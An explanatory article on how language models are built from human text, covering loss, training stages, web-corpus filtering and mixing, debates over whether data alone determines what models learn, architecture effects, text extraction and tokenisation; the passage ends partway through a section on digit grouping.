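# Does human training text determine what a language model can learn? How selection and pre-processing shape the result

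## How human text becomes a language model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Companies and research groups build one by training it on a corpus, a body of text that can hold trillions of words, much of it copied from the public web. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. People wrote most of the text and decided which of it to use, which raises the question of whether a model can know only what its text contains and do only what the writers could do. Answering that question requires knowing how text becomes a model.

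### Prediction and loss

A model reads and produces text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, in which one token covers a little under five characters of English web text on average. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

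Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove", and the model has read as far as the second "the". It might give "stove" a probability of 0.25, "table" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The training procedure then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In this case the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. It would have been 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. The procedure then slightly shifts each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that makes "stove" more likely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports 550 billion parameters. Because the text already contains the next token, nobody has to label anything, and the method can run over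 trillions of tokens.

The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A sense of scale helps. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, work out that a model giving equal probability to every token in their vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Their best model from a deliberately small sample of the web, 670 million tokens, reached 3.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 29 for the right token.

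OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. These much lower figures can't be compared with the 3.37, because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code, not web pages, and losses are comparable only on the same text. Loss will not fall to zero, because some of what people write, such as a stranger's name, can't be predicted from the text before it. OpenAI does not know what the lowest possible loss is.

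As loss has fallen, models have gained new abilities. In OpenAI's account, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make productive use of written-out reasoning, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody could have predicted these abilities from the loss alone, as OpenAI stresses. Loss also doesn't reflect every gain in ability, since letting a model reason in writing before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its loss.

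A language model is too small to lower its loss just by storing its training text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a family of models in two sizes, along with all of the training data. The smaller size has 7 billion parameters, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the size of its pretraining text as 23.7 terabytes. *It's All Training* (2026) cites an estimate, from experiments with random strings, that models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. For 7 billion parameters that is roughly 3 gigabytes, or one part in 7,500 of the text. The estimate is rough, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would leave room for only a small fraction of the text. The model must therefore store mostly regularities, such as spelling, grammar, widely repeated facts and the usual shape of a recipe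 or a proof. OpenAI accordingly describes pretraining as training a compressor.

### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains a model to predict the next token across the whole corpus. The resulting base model continues text and is awkward to use for anything else. In *It's All Training*, two models of 600 million parameters, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, gave no valid answers to multiple-choice questions until they had been fine-tuned on examples. Fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller collection of prompts and good answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of imitating text. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both part of post-training,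 which turns a base model into an assistant or an agent.

The stages differ greatly in size. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the specialised stages that follow and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore uses less than 1% of the tokens, but it takes a larger share of the time. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base version of their 32-billion-parameter model and another 9 on post-training, partly because they ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

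In practice, the stages of training aren't sharply separated. The Olmo team added a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training, with 100 billion tokens that already included instructions and worked-out reasoning. NVIDIA split the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra into two phases, with 15 trillion tokens chosen for breadth and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. OpenAI regards everything after pretraining as drawing out abilities that the base model already has. If that is right, the pretraining corpus matters even more than its share of the training time suggests.

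### One web page on its way into a corpus

A page on which a retired mechanic explains how to adjust a bicycle's gears, for example, usually goes through eight steps before a model is trained on it.

1. A crawler, a program that follows links from site to site, saves a copy of the page.
2. Text extraction strips away menus, advertisements and formatting code and leaves the mechanic's words.
3. Language identification, the work of a small classifier, estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the builder of an English corpus drops pages that fall short.
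4. Rule-based cleaning removes the page if it is very short, repeats itself or consists largely of symbols.
5. Removal of duplicates leaves a single copy if other sites have reposted the page.
6. A quality classifier scores the text by its resemblance to examples that the builders consider good.
7. Mixing settles how much text of this kind goes in beside code, scientific papers and other sources, and whether the page appears once, several times or not at all.
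8. Tokenisation cuts the surviving text into tokens, the form in which the model reads it.

Teams vary this order a little. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a small model for Hindi, follows it closely, starting with a blocklist of unwanted sites, but Ettinger and colleagues checked the language only after running most of their rules. The steps themselves hardly vary. *FLUX* (2026) finds that pipelines for Common Crawl, the free public archive of web pages that most developers start from, differ in their details but largely share the same core design. *CORTEX* (2026) compares four well-known web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and reports that all of them went through language identification and the removal of duplicates, though C4 skipped the step that isolates the main body of a page.

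Most web pages collected for training a language model are never used. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on text from 3.15 billion of them, or about one in eighty.

### Where people choose

The people who wrote the training text are not a cross-section of humanity. Common Crawl collects web pages by starting from a list of addresses that volunteers first compiled in 2008. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the result is not a random sample of the web. It favours wikis, news sites and blogs, and it leans heavily towards English. An active minority of users produces most of what is on the web, and that minority comes disproportionately from rich, industrialised, Western countries. Many of these writers don't know that their words went into a corpus.

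Somebody also had to choose the sources and the rules. For Olmo 3 those decisions included keeping only English, stopping the web crawl at the end of 2024 and blocking spam and adult sites. They also included the proportions of the mixture, which differ a good deal from those of the cleaned text that the team had to hand:

| Source in Olmo 3 | Tokens available after cleaning | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
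|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers from a preprint server | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The training mixture used by Ettinger and colleagues counts code three times and mathematical web pages more than four times, and leaves out nearly half of the available web text. To set these proportions, the team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the proportions, and took the mixture with the best prediction. Within the web text, this procedure sharply raised the share of science and software. But people had selected the tests, and in doing so they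 had in effect selected the text. When the team switched to tests that stressed mathematics, code or question answering, the procedure returned a mixture suited to that skill instead.

When a developer releases its training data, its decisions about what to keep or discard also shape the models that other developers train on that data. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026) came from collections that NVIDIA had released.

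Human judgment enters less visibly through the quality classifier. The classifier learns from a set of good text and a set of ordinary text, and someone has to choose the good text. Ettinger and colleagues chose a collection of instructions and answers, questions and answers from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations, and two sets of conversations with chatbots. They used a sample of web text as the ordinary set. "Quality" in this corpus therefore means, roughly, likeness to a helpful explanation, so the mechanic's page should do well if it reads like a patient answer to a beginner. Choosing different good text would produce a different corpus. Ziems and colleagues observe that when Wikipedia is the standard, the filter mostly preserves neutral, semi-formal American English in the third person. The Hindi project used another language model to grade educational value and toxicity,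 which makes the human judgment more indirect but doesn't remove it.

People make similar judgments in post-training, where they compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. These groups of people can be small or unrepresentative. Ziems and colleagues cite a widely used preference dataset from Peking University that relied on 28 annotators. Another dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers, but 89.1% of them identified as male and their median age was 26.

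### Text that models wrote

Current corpora also contain synthetic text, which language models write, usually from human originals. Sirovatka and colleagues report more than 8 trillion tokens of it for the Trinity models; by comparison, the largest model's training mix has 20 trillion tokens. Some 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from selected web pages that a model had rephrased, for example as questions and answers or in a teacher's style. The Olmo team kept exercises and chat-style text out of the first stage of pretraining, but synthetic text makes up nearly half or more of its midtraining mix. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, filtered and synthetic web text together account for about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second.

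*It's All Training* goes furthest, with a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that is entirely synthetic. The models trained on it needed no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because the corpus already contained instructions, answers and reasoning. The researchers generated this corpus from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of important subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. They also decided that a fifth of the generated questions should lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, so that the models would not learn to answer everything with confidence. Even when text is synthetic, people still choose its subjects and what it should teach.

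Three questions remain. How does the preparation of a text, from crawling to tokenization, shape what a model learns from it? Can a model learn something that its training text lacks, or do something better than the people who wrote it? And is its ability limited to subjects people have written a lot about?

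## What it means for data to determine what a model learns

The statement that data determines what a model learns can mean several things, and people often confuse them when arguing about it. The coverage claim is that a model learns only what its text contains. The sufficiency claim is that the same text produces the same model whatever the architecture, meaning the design of the network. The ceiling claim is that a model's ability cannot exceed that of the people who wrote its text, or extend beyond the subjects they covered well.

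One of these claims can be true while another is false. If every architecture drew the same new conclusions from a corpus, sufficiency would hold but coverage would fail. A model confined to the facts in its text could still outdo all of its authors by combining facts that no single author knew all of. Coverage would then hold, but the ceiling would not.

### The argument for a limit

Much of the intuition that models are limited to their text rests on a short argument:

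1. Training minimises the loss on the corpus.
2. The loss is lowest when the model copies the corpus's conditional probabilities, that is, how often each token follows each stretch of text.
3. People produced those probabilities.
4. So a trained model can only reproduce human patterns.

The premise about minimising loss is roughly true of pretraining, but not of reinforcement learning. Even in pretraining, no model reaches the minimum. Reaching it on a finite corpus would be undesirable, because almost every long stretch of text occurs only once, so the model would have memorised which token came next, which real models lack the capacity to do.

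The premise about conditional probabilities is a piece of mathematics, and it is correct for text that the corpus contains. Suppose the words "put the kettle on the" occur 100 times, 70 times before "stove" and 30 times before "table". A model that gives "stove" a probability of q and "table" the rest has an average loss at that point of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at q = 0.7, the frequency in the corpus, where it is 0.61. The same calculation applies to every stretch of text that occurs. A stretch that never occurs adds no term to the sum, so the model can respond to it in any way without changing its loss.

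Addition shows how much training data can leave undetermined. Suppose a corpus contains all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, with correct answers. One program adds the digits from right to left and carries. Another looks up each answer in a table of those sums. Both give the right answer a probability of 1 every time, so both have the lowest possible loss on the answers. For 347 + 588, the adding program works out 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then gets 13, then 9, and returns 935. The table has no entry for this sum, so the second program's output depends on how it was programmed to handle missing entries. It might return nothing, a random number, or 135, if it drops the hundreds and looks up 47 + 88. The corpus gives no basis for choosing between the programs, because they agree on every sum in it.

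Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, produced the same situation with a real network. They trained a small model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model openings that broke the second rule and checked whether it would still complete them with equal numbers of a's and b's. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained model never did. The researchers also trained two more versions with an additional training signal, one helpful and one deliberately harmful. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings, but they differed widely in how often they followed the first rule after the second was broken.

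Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for inputs that are very rare but have a probability above zero. In a simplified mathematical setting, they take a model that can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and construct another that lacks this ability even though its predictions are arbitrarily close to the first model's. Rare inputs contribute so little to average loss that this difference barely changes it.

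If loss doesn't determine which solution a model learns, inductive bias must. This is a learner's built-in tendency towards some solutions over others when the data allow several. Its sources include the architecture and the training procedure. Researchers often propose that networks tend towards simple solutions, which would favour the adding program over the table, though *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) calls "simplicity bias" a broad and vague description. What counts as simple also depends on the learner. Addition is simple for a person with a pencil, but Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues note in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) that it is known to be very hard for transformers, the standard architecture for language models, at least without special tricks.

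A model that has learned the rule for addition from 10,000 sums can work out that 347 + 588 = 935, although its text did not contain that sum. This is a problem for the coverage claim. The text contained the rule only in the sense that those sums fit it, and they fit endless other rules too. The coverage claim then becomes that a model learns only what its text implies, and what the text implies depends partly on the learner.

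The remaining premise, that people produced the probabilities, is mostly true, apart from synthetic text. But the probabilities describe the combined text of millions of writers, not what any one person would write, and curators set the proportions. The Olmo team, for example, counted the computer code in its data three times.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "human patterns" can mean two things. If it means only the particular strings that people wrote, the conclusion is false, as the sum shows. If it includes the rules behind those strings, the conclusion may be true, but it hardly limits what a model can learn, because the human rule for addition covers infinitely many sums that nobody has ever done. The argument doesn't establish the ceiling claim either, which would need the further premise that a model predicting a text can't be more capable than the people who wrote it.

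### The evidence that data is enough

James Betker (2023) made a well-known statement of the sufficiency claim in a short essay, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, when he had been at OpenAI for almost a year. He had trained many generative models and was struck by how similar the results were. He reported that large image generators built on quite different principles produced the same images when trained on the same data. He concluded that a model's behaviour is determined "by your dataset, nothing else", and that a name such as ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

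The essay reports no measurements, and its examples are images. Its claim applies only to models with "enough weights and training time". This makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a difference between two models to one of them not having trained for long enough. Experiments are needed to test whether the claim holds for language models of realistic size, which stop training well short of the minimum.

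Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran such an experiment, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of models at various points in training. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions, and plotted one against the other. As a model trains, its points trace a curve of the form

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

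where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the model could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted numbers. The curve describes how improvement in predicting text carries over to answering questions. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. They supplemented their own models with published ones.

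Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicates from one corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it little, although the architectures were very different. Llama is a transformer, in which "attention" layers let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, while Mamba reads from left to right and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once or the training settings hardly moved the curve at all.

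The comparison below comes from models with about 420 million parameters, after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Easy has school science questions, and HellaSwag has descriptions of everyday scenes for the model to continue. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Pretraining text | Architecture | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Average of five tests |
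|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (many sources, copyrighted parts removed) | Llama | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (many sources, copyrighted parts removed) | Mamba | 4.51 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.70 |

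On the exam questions, moving from general to educational web pages cut the loss by about 3, while changing the architecture changed it by at most 0.3. But the general web pages gave the best results on everyday scenes. Architecture mattered more on the school science questions, where Mamba's loss with the educational pages was 0.46 lower than Llama's. That is nearly as large as some of the differences between corpora.

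This is strong evidence that if two models learned from the same text and predict it equally well, they will usually do about equally well on common tests. That is a weaker claim than Betker's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether such models are alike inside or behave alike in other ways. They also point to possible exceptions. Some published models did not fit the expected curve, perhaps because they used the same parameters to read and predict tokens. Other researchers had changed the relation between loss and test results by growing a network gradually during training.

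The earlier *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found larger differences. Models with the same pretraining loss can differ on later tasks, and longer training and larger size both help even when the loss has stopped falling. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2022 differences appeared especially when the loss was close to its minimum, and the models that Mayilvahanan's team trained itself probably had losses well above their minimum. As models get closer to the minimum, the loss may be a weaker indicator of which of the remaining solutions they have found.

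### What the architecture contributes

A stricter test of sufficiency is to train several architectures on the same text and compare how they handle inputs unlike it. Mészáros and colleagues did this with artificial languages, including one in which every string begins with b and contains an even number of a's. Three architectures reached almost the same loss on ordinary test strings: 0.276 for an LSTM (an older design that reads from left to right), 0.274 for Mamba and 0.277 for a transformer. The researchers then gave the models openings that began with a and checked whether the completed strings had an even number of a's. The LSTM managed this 86% of the time, Mamba 59% and the transformer 45%, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer's results on this task varied greatly between five runs that differed only in their random starting point. On more complex languages, such as those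 with nested brackets, the transformer did best.

Architecture also affects how much text a model needs. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size memory as they process text. The hybrid matched the original's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer. If models with the same loss always had the same score, the two savings should be equal. The gap suggests that the hybrid scores slightly higher at the same loss, although the two models' training differed in small ways and exam scores are noisy.

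In smaller experiments with identical data and settings, Merrill and colleagues fitted the loss with a standard formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The coefficient B reflects how much a limited amount of text raises the loss. B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty, so the hybrid learned more from the same text.

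On some tasks the difference between architectures is closer to all or nothing. When Merrill and colleagues trained models to follow a long series of changes to a program variable, the transformer's accuracy dropped rapidly as the series grew, while the recurrent network's stayed near perfect. When the task was to retrieve one entry from a long list, the transformer was near perfect and the recurrent network fell to 68% at 128 entries. Only the hybrid mastered a task that combined both. The training text contained what the models needed in every case, but some architectures still didn't learn it.

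### Impossible languages

The longest dispute about built-in preferences concerns human language. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others hold that people are born with constraints on which languages they can learn, and that language models have none and are therefore "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by turning an English corpus into languages that no human could plausibly learn. Some versions scrambled the words of each sentence, some reversed all or part of a sentence, and others placed a verb's ending four words after the verb. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019, from scratch on each version and tracked its perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

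Ordinary English was the easiest to learn. Random scrambling was the hardest, followed by scrambling according to a fixed rule for each sentence length, and then by scrambling within short windows. Reversal and displaced endings made much less difference. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the model learns local patterns more easily, because words that help to predict each other tend to be close together in real languages and training on the next token favours such patterns. GPT-2 also learned the displaced endings more easily when the rule counted tokens instead of words, a bias that humans don't have.

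Two critical replies, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) and *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), object that the hardest "language" was a random shuffle, which destroys sentence structure, so any learner would do worse on it. The objection is fair for the random shuffle, but it doesn't apply to the fixed scramblings. Those are reversible, so each English sentence has exactly one scrambled counterpart, which is equally frequent, and a perfect predictor would have the same loss on both corpora. Any gap must come from the learner, and it can be large. In a later test in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2's perplexity was 23.2 on plain English and 36.8 on a fixed scrambling.

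It is much less certain whether the preference matches the human one. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages, using texts with the same content. GPT-2 learned each language better than its scrambled versions, except that it learned Italian with neighbouring words swapped about as well as real Italian. But it learned real Russian, Turkish and Arabic less well than English scrambled in windows of three, so no single threshold of difficulty separated real languages from impossible ones.

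Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a more negative result with nine languages and six alterations. The real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They used a different tokenizer, different text and different training settings. They accept that such choices could change the results, but they think a model that was really sensitive to what is humanly possible shouldn't depend so much on them. Several of their alterations were also mild, such as swapping the first and third words, so one would expect a small difference at most.

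Some of Kallini's coauthors have since moved away from the yes-or-no question. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a model's pattern of successes and failures reveals its biases, which may be soft and not specific to language. It adds that people in one experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as well as the real language. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes weakening the transformer's near-perfect memory for earlier words so that the model favours local patterns more. Who is right about human language doesn't matter for the sufficiency claim, because a learner's biases affect what it gets from a text even if they differ from ours.

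Jia and colleagues report that the gap shrinks in larger models. For displaced endings, it fell from 33% in GPT-2 to about 1% in a model with 14 billion parameters. But the larger models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were trained on the altered English. Because the models differ in both size and earlier training, the comparison can't show which of these reduced the gap.

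### Curation as an intervention

The same problem arises whenever someone tries to read the effect of a corpus off finished models. Suppose one company filters its web text strictly and another doesn't, and the first company's model is better. The filter may be responsible, or the first company may have had more computing power, a better architecture or more careful post-training. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, recommend treating curation the way medicine treats a drug, as an intervention on the training text. If Y(a) is the result a model would get under curation choice a, and Y(b) the result under choice b, the effect of choosing a over b is the average of

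Y(a) − Y(b)

with everything else the same. A finished model reveals only one of the two values. To obtain the other, somebody has to train a second model that differs in nothing but the curation.

Holding everything else the same takes some care. If a filter discards half the text, the builder must either train on fewer tokens or repeat what remains, and these choices may have different effects. A filter can also remove more than its target. Frauen and colleagues cite evidence that filters against toxic language disproportionately remove text in dialect, so a change in the model could come from losing either the toxic text or the dialect. Mészáros and colleagues also found wide variation between identical runs, so comparing one model per dataset gives weak evidence for a small effect.

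Fully retraining a model for every possible choice usually takes too much compute, so developers test their choices on small models, as the Olmo team did with its mixtures. This gives a controlled comparison at the small size, but developers must assume that the result carries over to the large model. The result is also established only for the architecture tested. Mayilvahanan's findings give reason to expect much the same effect on common tests in another architecture, but Merrill's give reason to doubt that this holds for every skill.

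## Transcription, text extraction and tokenisation

A printed book or web page has to become plain text before anyone can judge whether it belongs in a corpus, and the plain text has to become tokens before a model can train on it. Each conversion is meant to preserve the content but can lose or distort part of it. Researchers have measured the effect by converting the same documents in different ways and comparing models trained on each version.

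### Transcribing printed pages

The largest measured effect comes from old books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on English text from before 1931. Nobody published digitally then, so all of its text came from paper, mostly through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. In the team's sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, OCR misread "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4" and "everything" as "everytliinff".

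Levine and colleagues compared models trained on OCR text with models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. With equal computing power, conventional OCR gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcription, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search-and-replace rules raised that to about 70%. The team doesn't explain how it converted test scores into efficiency, so the percentages are better treated as rough estimates. Still, the gap is large, and the works were the same in every case. A likely reason is that a model can't predict where OCR errors will occur, so part of its training is spent on noise.

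In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) use simple cleaning steps. They rejoin words that the scanning software split at the end of a line, such as "im-possible", discard fragments that are mostly capitals or symbols, and delete library ownership stamps.

Newer OCR systems built on vision models make fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. Invented text would be an error in any corpus, and modern facts also defeat the purpose of a model meant to contain no information from after 1930.

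### Extracting text from web pages

Builders of large open corpora have mostly used one of three free programs, called extractors, to pick out the main text from a web page's HTML. jusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each by its length and its shares of links and common words such as "the". Trafilatura has more elaborate rules, which are also meant to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simple rules that run very fast. Common Crawl also supplies text it has already extracted, in WET files, but this text includes much more of the menus and other clutter.

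Extractors have to trade completeness against cleanliness. In the benchmark *WCXB* (2026), Resiliparse found 74.5% of the passages it should have kept and Trafilatura 69.5%. But Resiliparse also let through 22.8% of the passages it should have removed, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura.

The choice between dedicated text extractors made little difference to standard test scores, but using WET files lowered them. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of building training sets, trained models of about a billion parameters on the same web pages. The average test score was 24.1 with Resiliparse, 24.5 with Trafilatura and 20.7 with WET files, which several well-known corpora, including C4, had used. *DataComp-LM* chose Resiliparse because it was eight times as fast as Trafilatura. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) found the same pattern, with scores between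 44.0 and 44.7 for three extractors and 40.6 for WET files.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same pages, then applied the same quality filter and removal of duplicates to each version. The resulting models again had similar scores on standard tests, but only 39% of the surviving pages had survived under more than one extractor. The filter is applied to the extracted text, not the original page, so a page can pass in one version and fail in another. Extraction therefore unintentionally affects which texts are selected. When Li and colleagues kept every page that survived under any of the three extractors, they had up to 71% more tokens, or 58% more after another round of removing duplicates, and scores on standard tests were maintained.

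The choice of extractor matters much more for tables and computer code. Li and colleagues ran each extractor on web pages that contained tables or code, and added the extracted text to the training data of models with 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on questions about Wikipedia tables and on short programming tasks.

| Extractor | What happens to tables | What happens to code | Table questions answered | Programming tasks solved |
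|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | Cells separated by spaces; columns sometimes merge | Keeps code and most of its layout | 11.9% | 25.0% |
| Trafilatura | Converted to a marked-up table; some cells lose their contents | Keeps some code but loses line breaks and indentation | 3.7% | 24.0% |
| jusText | Usually removed | Often removed | 1.6% | 21.4% |
| Extra pages left out | – | – | 1.1% | 22.5% |

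With jusText, the table pages hardly helped, and the code pages did more harm than good. Most of the tables never reached the models, even though the pages containing them were in the corpus. The programming results are less clear. They come from adding the code pages late in training, and when Li and colleagues trained models from scratch, leaving those pages out worked slightly better than including any of the three versions.

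Equations are harder still to extract, because websites store them in many formats and some display them only after running a script. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, report that the usual extractors often drop or garble equations. They instead opened each page in Lynx, a text-only web browser that preserves the layout of equations and code, and had a language model remove the clutter and rewrite all the mathematics in one notation. They then trained a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters further, on a mixture that was 30% mathematical text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 44.2 with their corpus and 34.6 with FineMath, an earlier corpus of mathematical web pages. It also scored 43.5 against 29.2 on a programming test, although the team had been collecting mathematics and had kept only the code that appeared on the same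 pages. The new corpus was also about four times as large as FineMath, so better extraction can't explain all of the improvement.

A better-controlled test gave a smaller gain. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to label each block of a web page as main text or clutter. Because it only chooses among existing blocks, it can't add text that isn't on the page, as the newer OCR systems do. Running it on all 300 billion pages of Common Crawl would cost too much, so the team grouped pages built from the same template, ran the model on one page per group (0.4% of all pages), and turned its labels into rules for the rest. With the same pages and filters, models trained on this text averaged 50.8% on 13 tests, compared with 49.7% for models trained on Trafilatura's text.

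An extraction that looks more faithful isn't necessarily better training text. Ma and colleagues scored extractors from 0 to 1 on how well they preserve the structure of tables, measured by whether rows and columns are marked as such. Trafilatura scored 0.34 and Resiliparse only 0.02, yet Li and colleagues' models learned far more from Resiliparse's tables than from Trafilatura's. A model can apparently learn a good deal from a table whose cells are separated only by spaces.

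### Byte-pair encoding

Once the text is clean, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. Suppose a corpus consists of the word "ten" four times, "hen" three times and "tenth" twice. At the start, every letter is a token, so the corpus has 31 tokens and a vocabulary of four: t, e, n and h.

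| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | Tokens in the corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + n | 9 | en | 22 |
| 2 | t + en | 6 | ten | 16 |
| 3 | h + en | 3 | hen | 13 |

If the builder stops here, the vocabulary has seven tokens. "Ten" and "hen" are single tokens, while the rarer "tenth" takes three: "ten", "t" and "h". To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. For "then", it joins e and n, skips the second merge because no t comes directly before "en", and joins h to "en". The result is "t" and "hen", a split unrelated to the word's meaning.

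Real tokenizers work the same way, with a far larger corpus and up to a few hundred thousand tokens. Most start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any character in any language. Their cuts also often fall in places unrelated to meaning. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) tested nine tokenizers on Hindi and Marathi and found that at most 35% of each one's cuts inside words fell between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending.

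Developers fix the tokeniser's vocabulary before training, and the model can't change it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the tokeniser made little difference to scores on common tests. The effects of tokenisation are easier to see in arithmetic, spelling and languages other than English.

### Digits

Plain byte-pair encoding treats numbers like words, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. GPT-3 had such a tokenizer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every number of up to three digits its own token and cut longer numbers into threes from the left, which turns 12345 into 123|45. People group digits from the right, as in 12,345. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether the direction matters by putting commas into the numbers, which forces the tokenizer to cut at the commas. One of their sums looks like this in the two versions:

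- from the left: 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36
- from the right: 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

If the digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Grouping from the left misaligns the groups, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added.

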